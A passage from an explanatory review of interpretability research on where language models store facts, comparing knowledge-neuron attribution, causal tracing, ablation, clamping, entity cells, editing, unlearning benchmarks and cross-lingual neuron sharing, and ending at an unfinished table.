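The logarithm matters because the same increase in probability can mean different things in different layers. If the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.001 to 0.010 or from 0.500 to 0.509, the increase is 0.009 either way, but the log-probability rises by 2.30 in the first case and only 0.02 in the second. In Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, the method picked neurons in layers 23 to 31 without the logarithm and from layer 17 upwards with it.

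Yu and Ananiadou compared this score with seven others. For each one, they removed the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons on each prompt and measured the average probability of the correct answer:

| Rule for choosing ten neurons | Llama-7B | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 21.5% | 7.1% |
| Increase in log-probability | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Increase in probability | 10.0% | 3.7% |
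| Activation, weighted by the answer's rank in v | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Size of activation alone | 22.9% | 8.6% |

Their score did best, though only slightly better than the plain increase in probability. Removing the most active neurons made the right answer more likely, which again shows that activation is a poor way to find the neurons behind a fact. They did not compare their score with integrated gradients or causal tracing.

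A score based on direct contributions will mostly find neurons in deep layers, since earlier neurons often act through later ones. Yu and Ananiadou called the neurons that promote the answer "value neurons" and searched separately for the "query neurons" that activate them. A neuron with output vector v helps activate a later neuron with input vector k if v · k is large, so they ranked the candidates by this product. Removing the top 1,000 query neurons in the shallower layers cut the probability of the answer by about 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for random neurons.

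These neurons were chosen separately for each sentence and removed while the model processed it. The test shows which neurons the model relies on for one wording, but a paraphrase might depend on others. Some neurons are also involved in many facts. In GPT-2 Large, 71 value neurons were in the top 300 for more than half of the questions about capitals, compared with 18 in Llama-7B. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and Ireland, among other countries, so it is very unlikely to store a fact about any one of them.

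Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, dealt with shared neurons directly. They adapted integrated gradients to Llama-2-7B, where a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second number. They varied only the second number. To handle answers longer than one word, they turned each question into a multiple-choice question and measured the probability of the correct letter.

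The new step resembles a trick from search engines, which give less weight to words that appear in most documents. If a neuron passes the attribution threshold for n out of N questions, its final score is

score = attribution × log(N / (n + 1))

In a set of 552 questions, a neuron that passes the test for five gets about 47 times as much weight as one that passes it for 500. Chen and colleagues also discarded any neuron that passed for more than 30% of the questions. Some of these common neurons promoted words such as "and" and "to", and others promoted the letters "B" and "C".

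To test the remaining neurons, about 13 to 15 per question, they divided the effect on related questions by the effect on unrelated ones. A ratio of 1 means no selectivity. Suppressing the neurons gave a ratio of 5.6 on school subjects such as biology and geography, compared with 1.0 for an adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method. On factual questions in six languages, the ratios were 36.0 and 1.8. Ratios this large can come from a very small effect on unrelated questions. The practical gain was more modest, with suppression of these neurons changing 24.8% of the model's answers to the factual questions, compared with 16.0% for the older method.

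Removing common neurons makes the set more selective, but it can also remove neurons the model needs to produce the answer. If the model uses the same 20 neurons to recall every capital, this method would discard them. Multiple-choice questions change the task, because "Paris" is among the options and the model only has to select it.

These methods can therefore return different neurons for the same fact without any of them being wrong:

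| Method | What a high score means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients at the blank | The answer becomes more likely as the neuron's activation rises from zero | Neurons at earlier tokens, such as "France" |
| Causal tracing | Restoring a state brings the answer back | Which neurons within the state matter |
| Increase in log-probability | The neuron promotes the answer directly | Neurons that work through later layers |
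| Query-relevant neurons | The neuron affects this question and few others | Neurons that many facts share |

### Answers that come from the prompt

A model can also answer correctly by copying from the prompt instead of recalling a fact. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* by giving five Qwen and Gemma models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, then asking for one of the two. Since the answer is in the prompt, any units they found would be involved in retrieving it, not in storing a fact.

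They removed attention heads one at a time and kept those that mattered more for this task than for control questions. In each model, one to nine heads were enough to build a detector that recognised such requests with at least 99.5% accuracy on held-out examples. A search that removed heads in growing groups found only three to five of the original search's top 20, but removing the heads it found did just as much damage.

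Kadir and colleagues then looked for single units inside the heads. They call these units "neurons", but each is one dimension of a head's output, not a neuron in a feed-forward layer. They ranked the units by how much damage ablating each one caused, and separately by how well its activations distinguished the task. The two rankings had the same top unit in only one of the five models. In Qwen3-8B, one head distinguished the task perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but the unit in that head whose ablation caused the most damage reached only 0.665, no better than a random unit.

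The single units also did worse on new data, which consisted of internet records from another source and trivia questions. The whole heads kept an AUROC of at least 0.971, but the single units fell below 0.5 in three models, and one dropped from 1.000 to 0.285. Both the positive and the negative examples had changed, so it isn't clear which change caused the drop. Still, a unit that separates positive from negative examples well in one dataset may tend to rank them in reverse in another.

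Even the heads were not always specific. In both Gemma models, the detector responded to every question about a website's IP address when the prompt contained no record. Held-out accuracy had not revealed this problem.

### The same method finds grammar

If integrated gradients locates where facts are stored, it should presumably behave differently when the target isn't a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests this on grammar. It uses the same scores, thresholds and target of two to five neurons to find which neurons make BERT choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one.

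Researchers found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every pair of "these" or "those" with a noun. The singular neuron appeared for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", words the researchers had not used in the search.

By several measures, grammar was as localised as facts. The neurons for both were in the top layers, and similar cut-offs yielded the target number of neurons. Niu and colleagues also measured how similar the scores were across prompts, which requires no cut-off, and again found overlapping ranges for grammar and facts. A small set of high-scoring neurons is therefore not specific to factual knowledge. Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, applied the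 method to stereotypes in BERT models and found small sets of neurons for those too.

Niu and his co-authors go further and argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. One reason is that the effects were weak. Suppressing the grammar neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices, and in earlier tests they cite, editing knowledge neurons changed facts successfully between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". This neuron therefore seems to respond to which words occur together as well as to the grammatical rule.

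The criticism of the method is more convincing than the conclusion about knowledge. BERT made the right choice in at least 97% of cases before the intervention, so a neuron could contribute a lot without its removal changing the answer. The effect on "two" and "several" also suggests something more general than a link between particular words. Whether such a pattern counts as knowledge depends partly on the definition. Niu and his co-authors expect a model that has learned a new capital for Canada to accept the same fact stated in reverse, which is a reasonable standard but hard for a few neurons to meet.

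They raise a similar doubt about causal tracing. The separation between early feed-forward layers and late attention disappeared when they traced grammatical choices, and many traces of individual facts did not show it either. An average over 1,000 facts can show a clear pattern even if a large minority of those facts do not fit it.

### Do knowledge neurons store facts or route them?

Balogh (2026) goes further in *Darkness Visible* and argues that knowledge neurons route information rather than store facts. On this account, they control how strongly a layer changes the prediction, whatever the fact, so they can have a large effect on the prediction without containing the fact itself.

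Balogh first picked out 27 of the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last feed-forward layer (layer 11, counting from zero), based on their behaviour on ordinary text. Some are active on most tokens, and others push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in". Balogh then used integrated gradients to score the layer's neurons on 20 factual prompts. On average, the top 20 neurons for each prompt included 7.3 of these 27, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance.

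Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, because neurons that influence every prediction tend to score well on any prompt. More strikingly, eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the prompts had answers as different as "Berlin" and "Jupiter".

Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose on 17 prompts, hardly changed on two and fell on one. Balogh attributes this to the neurons favouring common words. After "The capital of France is", a sentence could well continue with "the" or "a", so removing neurons that promote those words leaves more probability for "Paris". Copying the activations from a prompt about one country to a prompt about another also never transferred the capital in five attempts.

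The increase is hard to reconcile with the original method, however. Dai and his co-authors kept neurons whose high positive scores indicate that they make the correct answer more likely. Removing them should usually make it less likely, as it did in BERT. If Balogh ranked the scores by absolute value, the top 20 would include neurons that make the correct answer less likely, and removing those would raise its probability. Alternatively, the neurons may interact so strongly that their joint effect is the opposite of what their individual scores suggest.

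Balogh also does not describe a paraphrase filter, and a set of the top 20 neurons is much larger than the original sets of about four. But the filter would probably not have changed the main result, because it removes neurons that respond to only one wording, and neurons that score highly on nearly every prompt would pass it. Filtering out neurons shared by many questions, as Chen and her colleagues later did, would be more likely to remove them.

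The original BERT results are evidence against extending the claim about routing neurons to BERT. If a few routing neurons dominated the scores in BERT, they would have passed the paraphrase filter and appeared in the sets for unrelated facts. But those sets shared only 0.09 neurons on average. Sets selected by activation went through the same filter and shared 1.92, so the filter doesn't remove this kind of overlap. Balogh leaves open whether the conclusion applies to BERT.

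The choice of layer also matters. Lv and colleagues found that "Paris" overtakes "France" at layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, before the layer that Balogh tested. Earlier layers could still store the fact even if the final layer mostly adjusts an existing answer, and Meng and his co-authors found that feed-forward layers had their strongest effects in the middle of GPT-2 XL. Balogh accepts that middle layers may promote correct answers and reports that no other layer of GPT-2 Small has a comparable group of routing neurons.

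The replication is good evidence that a high attribution score doesn't show that a neuron stores a fact, at least in the last layer of one small model. It is weak evidence that knowledge neurons in general are routing neurons. A fairer test would score the neurons in every layer of both GPT-2 and BERT, keep only those with positive scores, and apply the paraphrase filter. It would then remove the neurons that recur across unrelated facts and check whether ablating the rest still makes "Paris" less likely.

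## What happens when the units are switched on or off?

A high AP shows that a unit responds to a concept, and a high attribution score suggests that it contributes to an answer. Researchers test whether the model depends on the unit by changing the unit's activation while the model runs and comparing the output with that of an ordinary run. The result depends on whether they switch the unit on or off, and on which other units they switch for comparison.

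### Switching a concept on

After ranking units by AP, Suau and colleagues clamped the top k to a typical value for the concept:

clamped activation = average of u over the positive sentences

Here u is the unit's largest activation in a sentence, the same number that AP uses. Clamping keeps the unit at this value at every token, whatever the text. A unit that normally peaks only on the word "bird" therefore stays near its peak for a whole passage, which activates it more than most real sentences about birds would.

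The effect grows with k. With 40 units clamped for "bird", GPT-2 Large wrote about treasures and a horse. The sparrows appeared at 60, and at 80 the model wrote about ancestors riding on "chicken-like air wings". At 200, which is still only 0.048% of the units, the text broke down into repetition. In the product-of-experts account, the pressure towards the concept has by then overwhelmed the pressure towards plausible text. These are single samples, so the thresholds are rough.

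Clamping can also select one sense of a word. Clamping the units for "lead" the metal produced text about nickel, zinc and copper, while clamping those for a lead in a race produced text about a competitor who starts at the front. The method failed for "work" in the sense of something a person has made. Suau and colleagues got sentences that left the concept out when k was low and ungrammatical ones when k was higher. The best unit for this concept has an AP of only 0.85, so the failure fits the idea that units that detect a concept well are also good at inducing it, though this is only one concept.

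The best measurements come from a test of gender bias in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. The researchers combined occupations with phrases to make 1,037 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". They clamped more and more units for "man" or "woman" until "he" and "she" were equally likely, generating 100 continuations at each setting. The median prompt needed about 4 units for "man" or 15 for "woman", out of 221,184. Prompts with a stronger initial bias needed more. Of the 16 prompts that needed more than 20 units for "man", 15 were about nurses.

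Their best-known claim, that as few as three units can steer a model, appears to come from this test. Three units may be enough to shift a model's output from one common pronoun to another, but changing the topic to birds took about 60 units.

The choice of units matters. The top 30 units for "man" or "woman" raised the probability of the matching pronoun more than lower-ranked groups or ten random sets of 30 did. But random units are an easy comparison, because most of them have little to do with any particular concept. A harder test would use the top 30 units for an unrelated concept, such as smoke, clamped to their values on text about smoke.

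### Why switching the same units off can do nothing

Suau and his co-authors also tried to remove a concept from the output by setting its expert units to zero, but they report that this was not effective. A set of units can therefore be enough to produce a concept without being necessary for it.

Suppose a model writes about birds whenever its internal score for the topic reaches 2, and three separate groups of units can each add 2 to that score. On a neutral prompt, all three groups are inactive and the score is 0. Clamping one group on raises the score to 2, and the model writes about birds. On a prompt about sparrows, all three groups are active and the score is 6. Zeroing one group lowers the score to 4, so the model keeps writing about birds. A researcher can therefore switch a concept on through a single working route, but has to block every route to switch it off, including attention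 heads that copy information straight from the word "sparrow" in the prompt.

The strength of the clamp may also explain part of the difference. Holding sixty units near their peaks at every token could change the topic even if each unit contributes very little in ordinary text. In that case, clamping would show what the units can do under unusual conditions, and zeroing them would have little effect because they normally do so little.

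Setting a unit to zero does not always switch it off, either. A neuron in a hidden vector adds nothing to the stream when its activation is zero, but Suau and his co-authors also ranked units in the attention and feed-forward outputs, which may not be zero when the concept is absent. Setting each unit to its average on the negative sentences would imitate the concept's absence better.

### One neuron for each entity

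Yona and colleagues got much stronger effects from single neurons, which they call entity cells. The name refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. They found their candidates without AP or a negative set. For each entity, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a standardised value z, with 399 general prompts as the baseline, and then scored each neuron by its stability:

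stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron with z values of 12 and 15 on two prompts has a mean of 13.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so it scores about 122. One with values of 14 and 4 scores only 16. The score is high for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to the name, but responding to other names doesn't lower it.

The score is also unreliable when there are few prompts. A neuron with z values of 1.00 and 1.01 barely responds to the name, yet it scores about 202 because its standard deviation is almost zero, and so ranks above the neuron with values of 12 and 15. The researchers used two prompts per entity and acknowledge that this can make individual results unstable. Qwen2.5-7B has about half a million neurons, so some are likely to give nearly equal values on two prompts by chance.

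The study covers 200 popular entities and seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers (layers 0 to 5) for 99% of entities. The two exceptions, in layers 22 and 27, were "Power" and "Saw", which are titles but also ordinary words.

The suppression test, which produced the Barack Obama result, multiplies a neuron's activation by a factor that falls in steps from 1 to −3. A neuron passes if recall about its own entity drops substantially and the model does not break down. The 131 neurons that passed include some for every type of entity:

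| Type of entity | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 82 | 56 |
| People | 48 | 26 |
| Organisations | 6 | 4 |
| Other, mostly titles of films and shows | 64 | 45 |

The neurons for Peru, Brazil and Spain passed, while those for China, Italy and Mexico failed, so the failures are not limited to less famous countries. The stability score may have selected some of the failed neurons by chance.

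### Replacing a name with a neuron

The injection test, which activates a neuron in place of a missing name, used only the 131 neurons that had passed the suppression test, with two questions for each. With the name present, a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 109 of the 262 questions. The right neuron recovered 69 of those 109 answers (63.3%), while the average vector alone and a neuron for the wrong entity each recovered two. Using five neurons instead of one made almost no difference, raising the number of entities that passed from 41 to 42 out of 79.

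The comparison with the wrong neuron is the most convincing part of the study, because it shows that activating just any entity's neuron does not produce the answer. However, the 63.3% applies only to neurons that had already passed one causal test. It also depends on the strength of the injection. If m is the neuron's average activation across entities and v its usual activation for this one, then

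injected activation = m + s × (v − m)

For each entity, the researchers tried nine strengths, with values of s from 1 to 200. At s = 1, the neuron has the activation it would have if the name were present. At s = 200, its activation is far outside its normal range, and success shows what its output vector can do when greatly amplified. The success rate at s = 1 would be better evidence about ordinary recall.

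Yona and his co-authors also warn that scoring only the first token of an answer may reward word association. A neuron for Barack Obama could promote "Michelle" whatever the question, because the two names often appear together. Asking many different questions about each entity would distinguish word association from knowledge of the entity, since a neuron that only promotes associated words would promote the same ones every time.

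### Does the neuron respond to a word or to an identity?

The same neuron in layer 1 ranked first for Paris when the researchers wrote the name in several languages and scripts. Some of those scripts have no letters in common, so the neuron can't be responding only to particular letters. Barack Obama's usual neuron also ranked first for most misspellings of his name, and the same neuron ranked first for "FBI" and the agency's full name.

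Three pairs of entities, such as Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, share a neuron. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the name, so the shared neuron may respond to that word in any name rather than to a specific entity. But Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, so names with the same last word don't always share one.

These pairs also show a gap in the suppression test. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid both passed with the same neuron, as did Japan and the Empire of Japan. The test therefore accepts neurons that affect more than one entity, as long as they don't affect the entities used for comparison. Donald Trump is a distant comparison for Barack Obama. Asking about Barcelona and Spain after suppressing the neuron for Madrid would be more informative.

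### Entity cells in other models

The pattern held after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the same top neuron as the original model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. Other kinds of training may change more. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against locating components once and relying on those locations as training continues, and finds that gradient-based methods are better at identifying components that will matter later.

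Results from other model families were much weaker:

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, only five of the 200 entities passed both tests. The top neurons in these four models were generally deeper and more spread out across layers, and only 30% to 50% of the altered names led to the same neuron. In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also harmed recall about the comparison entity. Qwen3-8B gave noisier results than the main model, even though they belong to the same family.

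These models may spread each entity over several neurons, or the stability score may more often identify the wrong neurons in them. Yona and his co-authors suggest that differences in training data could be responsible. Until someone repeats the search with more prompts, the evidence for one effective neuron per entity comes mainly from Qwen2.5.

### Does localisation predict where edits work?

Clamping and ablation change activations only while they are applied, whereas editing changes the weights, so its effect persists. If a model stores a fact in a particular layer, we might expect an edit to work best there. Peter Hase and his co-authors tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly.

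For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer's states helped to restore the right answer. They then inserted a false answer at one layer at a time with ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues that changes the output weights of one feed-forward layer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

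Raising "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.95 as the capital of France would score 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

The correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Edits at layer 6 therefore worked slightly less well for facts that tracing placed there. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

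This result is less surprising given that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Tracing therefore had few failures to predict, and much of the 94.7% may reflect the poor results at the last layer. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

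One proposed explanation is that many layers could store a fact even though only some do. The residual stream sums the layers' outputs, so an edit in one layer can add a vector for "Rome" large enough to outweigh what the other layers add for "Paris". An edit can therefore succeed in a layer other than those where tracing finds the original information passing through.

### Edits that work in random places

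Wang and Veitch (2025) give an even clearer example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They started from an earlier method for making a model more truthful. It finds 16 attention heads whose activations distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each. In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, this worked much better at the selected heads than at random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standards, that would be good evidence that those 16 heads control truthfulness.

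Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits that they trained to produce truthful answers. Trained edits at the 16 selected heads did about as well as training throughout the model's attention layers, but trained edits at 16 random heads were often just as good. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own, though none of the five distinguished true from false answers well.

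The difference between the selected and random heads therefore depended on using the simple edit. A fixed vector calculated from a head's activations works best where those activations already separate true from false answers. A trained edit can give a head a new influence on the model's output even if the head previously had nothing to do with truthfulness, so its success shows only that later layers respond to the head's output.

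This may also explain why some editing studies find that location matters. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that when neurons were chosen at random, edits were less successful and the new knowledge was less likely to carry over to related questions. The two findings are compatible if a good location helps a limited edit but a flexible enough edit can work in many places. The same study found that selecting more neurons could improve an edit but increased the risk of changing unrelated memories.

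### Benchmarks with known locations

Ablation and editing can test a proposed location only indirectly, because no one knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, got around this by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each definition, they made a separate copy of the model, picked 1% of its neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the copy had memorised the text. They then checked how many of the chosen neurons each method could find when it also selected 1% of them:

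| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5% | 29.7% | 36.8% |
| Slimming | 48.1% | 19.3% | 39.9% |
| Ablating neurons one at a time | 24.9% | 4.1% | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| Activation times length of output vector | 3.0% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Hard Concrete and Slimming, which come from research on shrinking networks, learn which neurons can be removed while the model still reproduces the text, so they evaluate neurons together. Integrated gradients, the method used to find knowledge neurons, did better than chance in every model but missed nearly 96% of the right neurons in GPT-2 XL.

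Ablating neurons one at a time did no better there, although it seems the most direct test. When a memory is spread over thousands of neurons, removing any one of them changes little. In GPT-2 Small, both methods improved to about 54% when the researchers put each definition in only 0.1% of the neurons. A method's accuracy therefore depends on how widely a model spreads a memory, and that spread is unknown for facts learned in ordinary training.

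Chang and colleagues collected passages that models could already recite, including quotations, poems and computer code. They removed the neurons that each method selected for one passage, then checked whether the model forgot that passage and remembered the others. They removed neurons rather than editing them because removal gives a researcher much less freedom to create new behaviour. Removing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the target passage's tokens on average. That 0.5% is about 2,500 neurons, hundreds of times more than the four or so that Dai and colleagues assigned to each fact in BERT. Every method also damaged other memorised passages, so the selected neurons were not specific to one text.

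### Can unlearning methods find what they should erase?

Unlearning tries to remove specific information, such as someone's phone number, from a trained model. Many methods first locate the weights that seem responsible and then change them. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the location matters most when someone later tries to recover the information. If an edit blocks only the late components that extract a fact, the fact remains in the residual stream and another prompt may retrieve it. By this argument, it is safer to edit the earlier feed-forward layers that look the fact up.

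Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built a test of whether methods find the right weights. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from the existing PANORAMA dataset and trained versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on them. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change them all. An unlearning method then had to erase the details of the people in three groups without affecting those of the people in the other three.

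Existing methods appeared to work when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and later attacks could recover the erased details. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient-based method the true locations, it erased the details thoroughly, and the erasure resisted those attacks. This is the best evidence so far that knowing the location helps. Edits almost anywhere can make a model give a false answer instead of the right one, but lasting removal seems to require changing the weights that hold the information.

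The test is artificial because ordinary training would be unlikely to store a person's details in a random scatter of individual weights. Also, 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model is hundreds of millions of weights, so a method designed to find a few neurons could fail this test and still work on facts that are concentrated in a few neurons. But the poor results show that a model's answers alone are not enough to tell whether an unlearning method changed the right weights.

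### Neurons that everything depends on

Ablation can also mislead when it disables the whole model. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for units that are active whatever the task. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and several languages, and kept the units with the largest average activations on all four. They then removed larger and larger groups of these units until the model collapsed. They call the units in the resulting group keystone neurons, although their definition also includes units in attention layers.

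In Llama-3.1-8B, they found only 30 keystone neurons among 1,245,184 units. The instruction-tuned version had 90. Setting those 90 to zero reduced its scores on all four tests to zero, while removing 90 random units had little effect:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | Mathematics | Mathematics in several languages | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
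| Keystone neurons removed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random units removed | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |

The damaged model's score of zero on the general knowledge test shows that it was not giving usable answers, because guessing among each question's four options would score about 25%. Its perplexity on ordinary web text also rose from about 12 to 522, which means it had largely lost the ability to predict text.

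Suppose a researcher's top units for France include some keystone neurons. Removing the top units would leave the model unable to name Paris, while removing random units would not. The researcher might conclude that the top units store facts about France, even though the model can no longer answer any question. Comparing against random units rarely reveals this problem, because a random set of 30 units has only about a one in 1,400 chance of including any of the 30 keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. A ranking that favours large activations could easily include several.

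Ji and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Removing neurons with large weights did not cause the same collapse, and neither did removing random neurons from the same parts of the model or a much larger number of random neurons. Replacing each keystone neuron's activation with its average over a response was as damaging as setting it to zero, so the small changes from token to token are apparently essential. Researchers often use averages to make ablation gentler, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did with their grammar units, but with keystone neurons averaging is not enough to protect against this mistake.

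*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) also reports extremely small sets of critical neurons in every model it examines. Ji and his co-authors also found that training only the weights attached to keystone neurons improved mathematics and safety more than training the whole model. This doesn't show that mathematics is stored in those few neurons. It is another case where a successful change to some weights is little evidence of what they held before.

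### Which comparisons does an ablation need?

Each comparison rules out a different mistake:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same number of random units | Any removal of this size does damage |
| Random units with similar layers and activations | Large or central units do damage whatever they respond to |
| Units selected for another country | Any country's units have this effect |
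| Questions about neighbouring countries | The units serve a region or a type of question |
| Perplexity and unrelated tasks | The model has broken down |

For example, if some units are necessary for facts about Peru, removing them should make the model worse at naming Lima but not at naming Santiago or solving an equation. Removing the units for facts about Chile should make it worse at naming Santiago but not Lima. Running both tests gives stronger evidence than running only one, because it rules out the possibility that questions about Peru are just easier to disrupt.

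Removing even random units can do more harm than researchers expect. When Ji and his co-authors removed 126 random units from Qwen3-8B, the same as its number of keystone neurons, the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 94.2% to 63.8%. Researchers should therefore test many random sets, not just one, and report how much the damage varies among them.

Switching units on can lead to the same mistakes. A clamped unit may raise the probability of "Lima" because it promotes capital cities in general, so a researcher should check whether "Santiago" and "Quito" rise as well. Yona and his co-authors ran a similar check by injecting the wrong entity's neuron, but the strictest test would inject a neighbouring country's neuron and ask for the same kind of fact.

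## Do the same units serve a fact in every language?

A multilingual model can often name the capital of China whether we ask in English or in Chinese. It may store the fact once, where questions in any language can reach it, or it may have learned the fact separately from English and Chinese text and keep a copy for each language. We can try to tell which by finding the units behind the English answer, ablating them and then asking in Chinese. The Chinese answer should degrade about as much as the English one if there is a single store, but stay correct if there are two copies.

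### Removing English neurons and asking in Chinese

Removing the units found in English and then testing the model in Chinese can mislead in both directions. A model that stores the fact once for both languages still needs separate parts to write "Beijing" and "北京", so some of the units found in English may only promote the English spelling. Removing the whole set would then harm the English answer more than the Chinese one, despite the shared store. The set may also include units that matter for every question about capitals, or for everything the model writes. Removing those would harm the Chinese answer even if the model stored a separate Chinese copy of the fact.

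Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, designed a version of the test that allows for both problems. They take a fact that the model answers correctly in both languages and use integrated gradients to find the top 100 neurons for it in each. They then ask in Chinese, once with the English set ablated and once with the Chinese set ablated, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer drops:

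transfer rate = (drop from English set − baseline) / (drop from Chinese set − baseline)

Each baseline is the drop in log-probability from ablating the neurons for a different fact. Suppose ablating the English set lowers the log-probability by 1.3 and ablating the Chinese set lowers it by 2.4, with baselines of 0.3 and 0.4. The transfer rate is then (1.3 − 0.3)/(2.4 − 0.4) = 0.5. The rate should be near 1 if both languages use the same neurons and near 0 if each has its own. The researchers leave out answers spelled the same in both languages, such as "Paris" in English and French, because a shared neuron might only promote that string.

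They applied the test to billion-parameter models they had trained on English and one other language, changing only the tokeniser. One tokeniser spread its 64,000 tokens over 419 languages, and another spread the same number over the five languages in the study. Languages shared more neurons with the five-language tokeniser, whether sharing was measured by overlap or by ablation. How much they share therefore depends partly on how the tokeniser splits text.

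However, sharing more neurons did not make the languages more useful to each other. With every tokeniser, adding English to the training text helped the models predict French, made little difference to German, and worsened predictions of Arabic and Chinese. These results concern ordinary text rather than facts, but they show that two languages can share neurons without one benefiting from the other's training data.

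The result also depends on which different fact serves as the baseline. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, ranked the feed-forward units of Llama-2 by AP, using questions about one relation as positives and questions about other relations as negatives. Zeroing the top 3,000 units lowered accuracy for most relations, even on questions about people and companies not used in the selection. Some of these units also affected answers in other languages. A model could therefore share its units for "capital of" across languages while storing the individual capitals separately for each language. If the fact being tested is China's capital and the baseline is an athlete's sport, the shared "capital of" units will look like shared knowledge about China. Using Japan's capital as the baseline would avoid this, because both facts involve the same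 relation.

### Language-independent knowledge neurons

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) conducted an early search for neurons that serve the same fact in two languages. They used English and Chinese prompts such as "The capital of Tanzania is" with multilingual BERT (m-BERT) and mGPT.

They first changed the baseline in integrated gradients. Dai and his co-authors had raised each neuron's activation from zero to its real value. Chen and his co-authors instead start from the neuron's activation when one word is missing. They replace that word with a mask marker in m-BERT or an end-of-text marker in mGPT, and compute

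attribution for word i = (a − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ P′(bᵢ + α(a − bᵢ)) dα

Here, a is the real activation, bᵢ is the activation without word i, and P′ is again the slope of the answer's probability. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the full prompt and 0.5 without "Tanzania", the score for that word covers only the rise from 0.5 to 2.0. A neuron that stays at 2.0 whichever word is missing scores zero, although the original method might have given it a high score. The researchers add up the scores for all the words and divide the sum by the total for the neuron's layer.

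Scores tend to be larger in some languages than in others, so a single threshold would favour one language. Chen and colleagues therefore set each language's threshold as a fraction of the highest score for the prompt in that language. The neurons that pass the threshold in both English and Chinese are the language-independent knowledge neurons.

In m-BERT, the knowledge neurons for each language were mostly in the final layers, while in mGPT they were in early, middle and final layers. The language-independent neurons were concentrated in the last one or two layers of both models. This is surprising, because the last layers produce words in a particular language. Dividing each neuron's score by its layer's total may partly explain this, since a neuron can have a large share of the total even in a layer that contributes little.

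To test these neurons, the researchers suppressed or enhanced them and divided the change in the fact's probability by the change for an unrelated fact. They added the ratios for suppression and enhancement, so neurons with no selectivity would score about 2:

| Neurons changed | English, m-BERT | English, mGPT | Chinese, m-BERT | Chinese, mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
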